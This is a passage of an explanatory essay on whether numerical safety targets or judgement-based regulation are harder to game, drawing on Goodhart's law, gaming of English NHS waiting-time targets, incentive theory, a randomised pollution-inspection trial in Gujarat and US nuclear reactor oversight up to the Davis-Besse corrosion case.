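# Numerical safety targets and judgement-based regulation: which is harder to game?

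## Numerical targets, goal-setting duties and Goodhart's law

Safety regulation limits the danger that a firm may impose on its workers, its customers and the people who live nearby. Whoever writes such a limit has to settle how much danger is too much, and there are two broad ways of doing so. One is to state a number: no worker at a chemical works, for example, may face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the work in any one year. The other is to state a duty: the employer must reduce that same risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and an inspector judges whether the employer has done enough. (The figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration here.)

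Nobody can directly observe whether a site meets the number, although it looks easier to enforce. If 200 people work at the site and each faces exactly the permitted risk, the expected rate is one death in fifty years. If the risk were ten times the limit, the site would still have about one chance in seven of going a decade without a death, so a clean record is weak evidence that a site meets the limit. Firms therefore calculate the risk with a *quantified risk assessment*, which combines the frequency of accidents with their consequences. Suppose the gas tank leaks once in a hundred years, a given worker is close to it for 10 per cent of the time, and a leak kills one in five of those close by. That worker's yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000, so the site fails. A *numerical risk target* is therefore a stated limit on the estimated frequency or size of a harm. Regulators also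 watch *indicators*, measured quantities that stand in for a risk they cannot observe, such as the number of small leaks or overdue valve tests.

The duty is a form of *goal-setting regulation*, which fixes an outcome and leaves the firm to choose and justify the means. A *prescriptive rule* fixes the means. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the two with a cliff. A prescriptive regulator requires a rail 1 metre high along the edge, while a goal-setting regulator requires that people not fall over it. A numerical risk target is closer to the goal than to the rail, because the firm may choose how to meet it. Unlike the bare duty, the target sets a limit that anyone can read before an inspection.

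Penny and colleagues, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the consultancy Adelard, preferred goals to prescriptive rules for practical reasons. A firm that has carried out every prescribed action has met its legal responsibilities, so if an accident still happens, the people who wrote the rules appear to be at fault. Rules are also based on past experience, which is a poor guide to new technology, and they preserve the best practice of the year they were written. Financial regulators have their own version of goal-setting, *principles-based regulation*, which sets broad standards of conduct whose meaning emerges through supervision and enforcement.

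A firm under a goal-setting regime often has to set out its reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument starts from a top claim (the risks of this software are acceptable), breaks it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. Penny and colleagues write that "it is not enough to produce a safe system", because the regulator also needs explicit evidence to be convinced. A firm can have a safe system but lack convincing evidence that it is safe, or have convincing evidence for a system that is unsafe.

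### Numbers inside judgement, judgement inside numbers

Regulators rarely use purely goals-based or purely rules-based regulation, according to Decker's survey for the British government, *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (2018). They supplement goals with non-binding guidelines or "safe harbours" (conduct they agree in advance to accept as compliance), and they add exceptions to rules.

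The draft air traffic software requirements that Penny and colleagues describe combine judgement with a numerical scale. The main objective contains no figure. It requires risks to be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the British duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But the regulator grades the evidence it wants on a scale from 1 to 5, with more rigour at each step. The level depends mainly on how important the function is to safety. In practice the regulator would also want more from a project under stress, with inexperienced contractors and a long contractual chain, but the drafters could not find an acceptable way to put this into the published document.

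Numerical regimes, in turn, depend on judgement. According to Penny and colleagues, testing can support a reliability claim only up to an average of about 100,000 hours between failures, some eleven years of continuous running. Showing that a system meets a stricter figure also requires analysis, experience with similar equipment and engineering judgement. In the chemical works, the 10 per cent and the one in five were judgements of the same sort, although the answer was a number.

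Under a numerical target, the regulator settles a dispute by comparing an estimate with a published figure, whereas disputes over a duty depend much more on *supervisory discretion*, the freedom of officials to decide what to examine, what counts as a failing and how to respond.

### Goodhart's law

The standard objection to numerical targets comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, reviewed its poor results in a paper for a conference in Sydney, *Problems of monetary management* (1975). His later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2015), explains that central banks in several countries had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with national income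 in current prices, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

This led him to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based, he says, on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Part of the pattern may occur even if nobody changes their behaviour, because a relationship chosen as the steadiest of several in the past can be expected to look less steady afterwards.

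The mechanism behind Goodhart's joke is sound. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularities the law describes are real, not accidents of the data, but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If the institutions change, for instance so that people are rewarded for a figure, those who produce the figure have a reason to behave differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Goodhart also makes a point that people who quote his law usually leave out. Authorities want to show that they have hit the targets they set, so they may go easy on a firm that they see manipulating the result.

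The popular wording came later, from the study of audit. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, gave the version most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's remark about a tendency in statistical relationships, because it covers any measure that people aim at, whether or not anybody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways a measure can fail under pressure, and only one of them, the adversarial kind, needs an opponent who sets out to exploit the measure.

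### How people game a number

*Gaming* here means improving the evidence that a regulator relies on without reducing the risk it should reflect. The manager of the chemical works could, for example, alter the measurements by logging a leak as planned maintenance, or alter the model behind the risk estimate. In the earlier calculation, the worker stood near the tank for 10 per cent of the time and the risk came to 2 in 10,000. If the analyst writes 5 per cent instead, the risk estimate falls to 1 in 10,000 and the site passes with no change to the tank. The new figure may be correct, because the shift pattern may really have changed, but an outsider who sees only the result cannot tell.

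In a third method, managers move effort towards whatever the target measures and away from everything else, without falsifying any records. Valve tests are always on time, for example, while a corroded pipe that no indicator covers gets worse. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call both this and false reporting "output distortion", and note that Soviet factories met their production targets for decades while neglecting quality.

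The remaining way to game a target is to stop just inside the limit. An operator who could easily reach 1 in 50,000 has no reason to do better than 1 in 10,000, and one who already does better can let standards slip. If the regulator responds by basing next year's target on this year's performance, a manager who does well gets a harder target. Bevan and Hood quote the Soviet rule of thumb that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent and never by 125. They note that fixing either problem makes the other worse. On paper at least, a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable sets no fixed level at which an operator can stop.

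### Waiting times in English hospitals

Bevan and Hood tested these ideas on England's National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded public health system. From 2001 to 2005 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, the body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe these ratings as a process of naming and shaming. Managers could also lose their jobs over poor scores, and a small set of key targets, many about waiting, counted heavily towards the rating.

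Reported performance improved fast. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments; by the spring of 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Some ambulance trusts had been reaching 40 per cent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, against a target of 75 per cent. After the target began to count towards star ratings, the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than twelve months for a first planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

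The comparison with the other three countries is good evidence that the targets changed something, but how much patients benefited is less clear. For 2002/03 the official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts had dealt with 90 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, but in an independent survey only 69 per cent of patients reported being dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure 77. Both rose by similar amounts, which suggests that waiting times did improve even though the official figures were inflated, although patients' memories of how long they waited are also inexact.

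Other evidence was clearer. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of responses at each minute should tail off smoothly, but some trusts' records showed a spike at eight minutes, as if staff had altered times of eight to nine minutes to meet the eight-minute target. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. At five of the nine, the adjustments came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

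Some hospitals reported accurate figures but changed how they ran their services to meet the targets. Managers drafted in extra A&E staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Another target required a bed within twelve hours of an emergency admission, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. In the most serious case, an eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

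Bevan and Hood estimate that a significant minority of organisations gamed the targets, between 7 and 33 per cent in the studies they cite, and they concede that the evidence emerged haphazardly. Nobody systematically audited the reported figures, even though much of the data came from the trusts under assessment. Bevan and Hood call this the "audit hole" and suspect that it suited the government, which is Goodhart's point about authorities that want to claim success. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the regime worked, because managers concentrated on waiting times and waiting times fell sharply. Both views can be right, since waits fell and the reported figures exaggerated the fall.

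How the gaming came to light matters for the choice between numbers and judgement. A spike at eight minutes stands out because the target is eight minutes, and the gap between 90 and 69 per cent exists because both figures measure the same precisely defined thing. If the government had instead told hospitals to treat emergency patients as promptly as reasonably practicable, ambulance crews would have had no threshold to move times across, and the eye clinic would have had less reason to sacrifice its follow-up patients. But a hospital could still have falsely presented itself to inspectors as doing all that was practicable, and no patient survey could have contradicted it without a stated figure for comparison. *Concealed gaming* is gaming that leaves no discrepancy for an outsider to measure because nobody stated a fixed standard.

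Bevan and Hood recommend adding some judgement to targets through unannounced visits, some uncertainty about what assessors will check, and face-to-face scrutiny, which they think is far less vulnerable to manipulation than reported data. Staff talk to visitors, so a visit might have exposed a failing heart surgery unit in Bristol, where staff were distressed by what they saw. Bevan and Hood do not propose replacing targets with judgement, and evidence on doing so is thin. Decker found little systematic research comparing the approaches. He reports creative compliance under detailed accounting rules, but also complaints of weak accountability under goals, and firms that mistook a move to goals for a sign of laxer enforcement. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there is an empirical basis for preferring goals to prescription and reached no definitive answer.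 The best available evidence on whether judgement reduces gaming, or only removes the standard needed to detect it, therefore comes from industries that have worked for decades with numbers, duties or both.

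## Does judgement resist gaming or hide it? Theory and one field experiment

Economists developed much of the theory of gaming by studying whether employers should pay staff by a formula or by a manager's opinion. Regulators face a similar problem because they cannot see everything a firm does. The chemical works, with its valve tests and corroded pipe, can illustrate the main arguments. All its figures are invented.

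### Effort follows the measure

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a person has several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose the manager of the works has ten hours a week for safety. Valve tests count towards the firm's rating and pipe checks do not. The first five hours on either task remove three units of risk each, and every further hour removes one. A manager who splits the time evenly removes 30 units. If the regulator rewards valve tests alone, the manager spends all ten hours on them, which doubles the indicator but removes only 20 units of risk (15 + 5), a third less than before.

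Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer cannot measure an important task, it can be best to weaken the rewards for the measurable ones, or even to pay a fixed wage. Their argument applies only if the two tasks compete for time. If the crew had to walk along the pipes to reach the valves, rewarding valve tests would do no harm. The argument also depends on the manager doing a fair amount of work unprompted. A manager who would spend only two hours on each task removes 12 units, so even the distorting target, which removes 20, is an improvement. In this example, the target does better if the manager would otherwise spend less than about three hours and twenty minutes on each task. The worst English ambulance trusts may have been below that kind of threshold before their target began to count.

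Judgement can correct a distorted measure if the assessor notices things that no formula covers. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, 1994) models an employer who combines a formula with a discretionary bonus. The works' owner, for example, might inspect the pipes and pay the manager according to their condition. But the formula still rewards the work it measures. If it pays £10 for an hour on valves, and the owner notices only half the hours spent on pipes, the manager will favour the pipes only if the bonus is worth more than £20 for each hour noticed.

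The manager must also trust the owner to pay the bonus, because no court can verify the owner's opinion of the manager's work. Suppose the bonus costs £5,000 and the manager's trust is worth £2,000 a year to the owner. Ignoring interest, the owner loses by breaking the promise if the two expect to work together for more than two and a half years. If a better formula would secure £1,500 of that £2,000 without trust, trust adds only £500 a year, and the promise is credible only if they expect to work together for ten years or more. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found that a good enough formula can undermine judgement in this way, although in other conditions the two work best together. A regulator faces the same temptation when a firm admits a fault in the hope of lenient treatment. Punishing the firm makes officials look tough once, but other firms then stop admitting faults.

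Uncertainty about the criteria is another way to keep effort balanced. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, studied schemes in which the person under assessment does not know in advance how much each task will count. Suppose the owner tosses a coin at the end of the week and pays £10 an hour for either valves or pipes. Ten hours on valves bring £100 or nothing, while five hours on each bring £50 for certain. The average is the same, so a manager who dislikes risk splits the time. But some risk usually remains, and people want compensation for bearing it. Bevan and Hood recommended some uncertainty about what assessors will check for a similar reason. This kind of uncertainty does not require judgement. A regulator could publish ten precise numerical tests and draw two of them at random after the year has ended.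 Firms would not know in advance which tests would count, and outsiders would still have a fixed standard to check.

### Influence, favouritism and the cost of deciding later

One argument against judgement is that assessors' own interests can distort it. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel, 1996) models supervisors who like some subordinates better than others and value the power to reward them. Their ratings reflect personal preference as well as performance, so the organisation gives the ratings less weight and relies more on bureaucratic rules. Discretion therefore loses some of its value even when the supervisor knows the work well.

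Subordinates also respond to judgement: if an inspector's opinion matters, a manager gains by trying to improve it, which takes time away from work on the plant. Suppose the manager spends four of the ten hours rehearsing staff, repainting the control room and polishing documents, and divides the rest evenly between valves and pipes. The plant then removes 18 units of risk, fewer than the 20 under the crude valve target. This gaming is also concealed, and only another inspection could reveal it.

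Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. He defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard gets its content afterwards, as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was excessive. Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to follow and apply. As a hypothetical example, a numerical limit for chemical works might cost £1 million to develop and £1,000 per site to check, while a general duty might cost £50,000 to draft and £20,000 per site to assess. The duty would be cheaper for 20 sites, at £450,000 against £1.02 million, but the limit would be cheaper for 1,000 sites, at £2 million against about £20 million. The two would cost the same at 50 sites.

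This reasoning favours judgement for a few unusual installations and numerical targets for many similar ones. But it considers only cost, and the cheaper form may also be easier to game. Under judgement-based regulation, a firm cannot aim just inside a limit that has not yet been set, but it can try to influence the person who will set it.

### The size of the worst errors

These models treat a measure as good or bad. How badly a measure fails under pressure also depends on the kind of errors it contains. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves this for a simple case. In that case, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error unrelated to G. As the regulator selects more strictly on M, the surviving scores become more extreme, and a very high score may no longer indicate a high G.

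Suppose a clerk measures the heights of a thousand people with a tape that is accurate to a centimetre. The tallest person on the list will be tall. If the clerk also misplaces an occasional digit when typing up the list, the top entry is probably a typing error, although most of the list is as accurate as before. Statisticians call the tape's errors thin-tailed, because large ones hardly ever occur, and the clerk's heavy-tailed, because large ones are rare but far from negligible.

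El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when errors are normally distributed, and so have thin tails, the correlation between score and goal fades extremely slowly among the top scorers, so selecting for higher scores keeps working. When errors are exponential, with somewhat heavier tails, and the goal has a maximum, the expected goal rises and then levels off. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for still higher scores is useless. The strong form, in which doing so causes harm, can occur when errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail.

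The reversal occurs because dangerous sites need larger errors than safe ones to get a high score. Suppose true safety lies between 0 and 1, and the chance of an error falls with the fourth power of its size. Among sites that score above 2, a site of safety g has an expected score of 2 + (2 − g)/2, which is 2.5 for the safest sites and 3 for the most dangerous. A higher score in this group is therefore a sign of lower safety.

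If a heavy-tailed measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting a group smaller than about the top half. At 0.99, the top 14 per cent can be selected, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. For normal errors, their rule of thumb allows selection down to about one site in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99. A pass mark that most firms can meet therefore puts much less strain on an indicator than a league table that rewards the best few.

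Gaming breaks the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal, because dangerous sites have the most reason to inflate their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors are worst where the goal is worst, and maximising the measure makes the expected goal fall without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined such links more generally in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the case they call benign, goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. Pushing the measure higher then keeps improving the goal, even if worse sites tend to inflate more. In their heavy-tailed example, low goals produce large errors, and the expected goal shrinks towards zero as the threshold on the measure rises. With a tail exponent of 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter.

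In this mathematics, M can be an inspector's verdict as well as an instrument reading. Both contain errors, so the theory favours judgement only if judgement makes fewer very large errors. It may, since a visitor can see that a site with perfect paperwork is falling apart. But an inspector who has trusted the same managers for ten years can be badly wrong. Whether judgement makes fewer very large errors overall is an empirical question.

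### Telling resistance from concealment

If judgement resists gaming, firms that assessors rate as safe should do well on a later measurement that neither the firms nor the assessors control. If judgement hides gaming, ratings will improve without any improvement in that measurement. Firms must not expect the measurement, or at least must not be rewarded for doing well on it, because otherwise they will treat it as another target. The survey of English A&E patients provided this kind of independent check on the four-hour target.

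Regulators can also send a second inspector to the same site without showing them the first report. Large disagreements show that a rating depends on who gave it, as bank examiners' ratings sometimes do. Agreement is weaker evidence that the inspectors' judgement is sound, because both may have read the same polished documents. It is stronger evidence if one of them arrived unannounced and talked to the staff.

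Comparing regimes directly is misleading where regulators reserve judgement for complicated and dangerous sites, because those sites will have worse accidents under any regime. Randomly assigning many similar sites to either a numerical limit or an assessor removes this problem, since a later difference in harm is then unlikely to come from the sites themselves. Regulators rarely agree to this for serious hazards, but one pollution board in India agreed to let random assignment replace part of its officials' discretion.

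### Random inspections in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, sets numerical limits on pollutant concentrations and a minimum number of inspections per plant. Its Pollution Control Board had too few inspectors to meet the minimum, so officials chose which plants to visit and when to impose costly punishments. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised experiments, discretion lets officials concentrate on the worst polluters but also lets them pursue personal goals, which fixed procedures prevent.

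Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the two with the Board's help. They assigned half of 960 heavily polluting plants to extra inspections from August 2009. Each treated plant was due about three visits a year, one early in the year and then a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The programme more than doubled the number of inspections and allocated the extra ones at random instead of letting officials choose the plants. At the end, the researchers took their own pollution readings and did not share them with the Board.

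The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) describes enforcement at one plant. Inspectors visited in September 2008, and the Board ordered the plant to close the following January. The plant installed equipment to cut its pollution, but inspectors returned and apparently found the remedy inadequate, and the Board ordered closure again in May. The owners then changed the production process, and the Board let them reopen in late June. Officials who made such decisions did not know whether an inspection report came from the treated group, and they reacted similarly to similar reports from both groups.

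Doubling the inspections had little effect. At comparison plants, about 61 per cent of the researchers' readings were within the legal limit, and extra inspections raised that share by less than 4 percentage points, a change barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers then recalculated compliance as if the limit were two, five or ten times higher, and found no clear effect at any of these. The simplest interpretation is that some plants slightly over the limit came just under it, while the heavy polluters did not change. This fits the prediction that firms stop just inside a numerical limit, although the estimate is too imprecise to settle the question.

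Random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the officials' own visits did. To estimate the effect of the officials' choices, Duflo and colleagues built a model, fitted to the experiment, in which the regulator sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and allocates inspections to reduce the total. In the model, half the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expect to be dirtiest may receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

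The officials achieved this with poor information. The model divides the variation in pollution that a plant's recorded characteristics do not explain into a part that officials can see, with a standard deviation of 0.111 on a logarithmic scale, and a part that they cannot, with a standard deviation of 0.866. Officials therefore saw less than 2 per cent of this variation, calculated from the squares of the two figures. Changing the assumptions fixed in advance barely altered the result.

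Such a weak signal can still be valuable because some plants pollute far more than others. In the model, a plant that runs its cleaning equipment cuts its emissions by about half. A plant at ten times the limit therefore cuts five times the legal amount, while a plant at the limit cuts half of it, so even a slightly better chance of visiting the first plant is worthwhile. The simulations in the supplement show that an official who knows little should concentrate visits on the few plants that look worst, while one with better information should spread them more widely.

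The officials did know something that their files did not contain. Among the comparison plants, those with high readings in the researchers' survey received more inspections over the following year, although the Board never saw the readings. Plants at five times the limit or more had about 0.7 extra visits, against an average of 1.4 for all plants. The pattern remained after Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the Board's own earlier measurements and penalties. Perhaps the inspectors had heard complaints or remembered earlier visits. This evidence counts against favouritism as the main influence on their choices, because officials protecting their friends would have had no reason to pursue hidden pollution.

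The result supports using judgement to decide which plants to inspect, but it does not test judgement about what emissions are acceptable, because every plant in both groups had fixed numerical limits. Without those limits, the researchers could not have identified the plants in breach, although they could still have compared emissions.

A companion trial with the same Board shows how badly firms and their auditors can abuse a numerical limit. After farmers sued over effluent in an irrigation canal in 1995, the Gujarat High Court ordered polluting plants to have independent audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Reported readings clustered just below the limit, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie, 2019). This cluster resembles the spike at eight minutes in the ambulance records. The reformers kept the limit but assigned auditors at random,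 paid them from a central fund and had other agencies recheck a random sample of readings. These changes cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, and pollution fell too. So in Gujarat discretion improved the choice of plants to inspect, while independent checks on a fixed limit exposed and reduced the gaming.

### Rare disasters and the cases that inquiries leave behind

A field trial can study pollution because inspectors can measure it on any working day, but reactor meltdowns and oil platform explosions are too rare for a comparable trial. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 plant-years under one regime and half as often under another. A researcher would need 100,000 plant-years in each group to expect ten accidents in one and five in the other, and even that would be weak evidence of a difference. With 480 plants per group, as in Gujarat, the trial would last more than two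 centuries.

The officials' skill may not transfer to preventing catastrophes either. Smoke, smells and complaints reveal a filthy plant, and a wrong guess wastes one visit. The site most likely to explode may look the same as its neighbours, and its inspectors may never have seen the kind of failure they must anticipate. The Gujarat estimates also concern total pollution, whereas with catastrophes a single large misjudgement can outweigh hundreds of good judgements. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's reasoning, the size of the worst errors then matters most, and a trial that measures total effects reveals little about it.

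Most of the detailed evidence on catastrophic risks comes from inquiries, which governments set up after disasters. The oil platforms Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft and Silicon Valley Bank are well documented because they failed. If 60 per cent of all safety cases contained a serious flaw that had no effect on accidents, investigators would still find such a flaw in about 60 per cent of the accidents they examined, and it would look like a cause in each report. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time.

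This selection distorts the comparison between numbers and judgement. Routine statistics can expose the gaming of a number before anybody dies, whereas investigators usually find concealed gaming only when they can demand internal documents and question staff under pressure, which mostly happens after a disaster. Gaming may therefore seem more common with numbers because it is easier to find, and failures of judgement may seem more disastrous because people mostly look for them after disasters. An inquiry is good evidence of how a particular assessment went wrong, but to learn how often assessments go wrong, investigators would have to examine sites where nothing happened just as thoroughly.

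## US nuclear reactors: numerical safety goals and performance indicators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has published colour-coded ratings of every operating US plant since 2000. These ratings give investigators a record of plants where nothing went wrong, which they seldom have when they study disasters. Most of the colours for reactor safety depend on estimates of how likely a plant's fuel is to be damaged, and those estimates stem from a policy on how much risk a reactor may add to the lives of people nearby.

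### From deaths to core damage

The NRC proposed the policy in February 1982, began a two-year evaluation in March 1983 and issued the final version in August 1986. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), its general aim was that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power. The policy also set two numerical goals: a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the average neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the local population's risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. The commissioners did not make these goals binding. According to the NRC, the goals mainly influenced later guidance, including the cost-benefit rules for imposing new requirements on existing plants. The NRC also notes that they do not cover workers, the environment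 or sabotage.

Regulators could not check such goals by counting deaths, for the same reason as at the chemical works. About 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit for sudden death is 5 in 10 million a year, or one death every 200 years among 10,000 neighbours.

To calculate the risk, an analyst has to estimate how often the reactor core will overheat and melt, how often large amounts of radioactive material will then escape, and how many people the release will kill. The number of deaths is the most uncertain of the three and differs from site to site, because it depends on the wind, the local population and the speed of the evacuation. The NRC therefore mostly uses the other two. *Core damage frequency* is the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year, and the working target is 1 in 10,000. *Large early release frequency* counts only large releases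 that happen before people nearby can evacuate, and its target is 1 in 100,000.

A few rounded assumptions link these accident frequencies to deaths. Suppose a large early release gives a person living close by a 3 per cent chance of sudden death. At one release in 100,000 years, that person's risk is 3 in 10 million a year, below the goal of 5 in 10 million. The ordinary yearly risk of dying from cancer is about 2 in 1,000, and the goal limits the added risk to a thousandth of that, or 2 in a million. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years and gives a neighbour a 4 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer, the added risk is 4 in 10 million a year, a fifth of the limit.

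Both frequencies are indicators in the sense used here, and they track deaths only while the assumptions hold. If a town grows up beside the plant, or a bridge on the evacuation route closes, expected deaths rise but the core damage frequency stays the same. The goals also omit some harms. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan drove well over 100,000 people from their homes, and neither goal covers displacement. Operating experience cannot confirm that reactors meet the targets, because even if all 95 American reactors were exactly at the limit, the country would expect only one core damage accident in about 105 years.

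In 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how staff should use the frequencies of core damage and large early releases when an owner asks to change the terms of a licence, for example to test a backup generator less often. Staff will normally consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million a year to the core damage frequency. They will consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total remains below 1 in 10,000, and will normally refuse a larger one. The thresholds for large early releases are ten times lower. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 4 in 100,000, staff would consider a change that adds 3 in a million but would normally refuse one that adds 2 in 100,000.

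Whatever the estimate, the owner must comply with existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, preserve safety margins and monitor the results. Staff also consider the cumulative effect of earlier changes, because an owner could otherwise divide a large increase into many small ones.

### Green, white, yellow and red

Until 2000 the NRC rated plants mainly by judgement, in a periodic review called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Critics found the review inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque, according to *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners. The review's replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Four concern accidents: preventing the events that start them, keeping emergency systems ready,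 keeping the barriers around the fuel intact, and preparing for an emergency. The other three are radiation safety for workers, radiation safety for the public, and security.

Owners report performance indicators for the cornerstones every quarter. One of them is the number of unplanned *scrams*, or rapid shutdowns, in 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year. The indicator is green for up to three scrams, turns white at a fourth, and turns yellow and then red at higher rates. King calls scram data objective and generally not open to interpretation. That is fair, because a reactor has either shut down or not. But a shift supervisor whose plant has already had three scrams has a reason to hesitate before ordering another by hand, and hesitating may be more dangerous than shutting down.

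Inspectors supply the other half of the evidence. At least two work permanently at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. When inspectors find a fault that the owner should have prevented, they first decide whether it is more than minor. If it is, analysts estimate how much it raised the yearly core damage frequency. An increase below 1 in a million makes the finding green, up to 1 in 100,000 white, up to 1 in 10,000 yellow, and anything above that red. Faults in areas such as security, where core damage is a poor measure of their seriousness, have their own scales. The colours determine how much extra inspection the plant gets.

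### How a finding changes colour

Suppose inspectors discover that a valve on a backup pump had been in the wrong position for 30 days. While the pump was out of action, the plant's core damage frequency was higher by 3 in 100,000 a year. Averaged over a year, the increase is 3 in 100,000 × 30/365, or about 2.5 in a million, so the finding is white.

The owner then argues that in a real emergency the operators would have seen the closed valve and opened it by hand. If the analyst accepts that they would have succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and that opening the valve would have prevented every accident the fault made more likely, only 30 per cent of the increase remains. That is about 0.74 in a million, so the finding is green.

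The finding turns green when the estimated chance of recovery is just over 59 per cent. Analysts estimate this chance from the time available, the stress on the crew, the clarity of the procedures and the crew's training, and no method can reliably distinguish 55 per cent from 65. The 30 days may also be open to argument. If the valve could have closed at any time between two monthly tests, analysts commonly assume that the fault lasted for half the interval, or 15 days. The increase is then about 1.2 in a million, and a 19 per cent chance of recovery is enough to make the finding green.

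None of this has to be gaming. If the crew really could have opened the valve, the risk was lower, and the NRC can test the claim by watching crews attempt it in a simulator. But an owner who expects a white finding can ask to argue the case before the NRC decides, and can appeal afterwards. An owner has no reason to correct analysts who have underestimated a fault. Over many findings, mistakes that hurt owners are therefore more likely to come to light than mistakes that help them. Published totals of white, yellow and red findings cannot show this, because a finding that began as white and ended as green counts only as green.

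Owners have contested the rules as well as individual results. Power Magazine reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, asked the NRC to close white findings as soon as inspectors had finished their follow-up. NRC staff declined and warned that an indicator could return to green even if the owner had corrected nothing.

### Davis-Besse

In August 2001, after cracks were found at another plant, the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to do so by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

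In March workers found a cavity in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick, not designed to carry the load, was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The plant's performance indicators were green at the time. One of them covered coolant leaks, but the leak was small, and total leakage from sources the operators could not identify was about 0.2 gallons a minute, well within the licence limit of 1 gallon a minute. Other warning signs had no indicator. Rust was clogging the filters of radiation monitors inside the containment building so quickly that staff had to change them every day or two, and a photograph from the refuelling in 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. As with the corroded pipe, no indicator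 covered these signs, but here inspectors also had access to some of the evidence.

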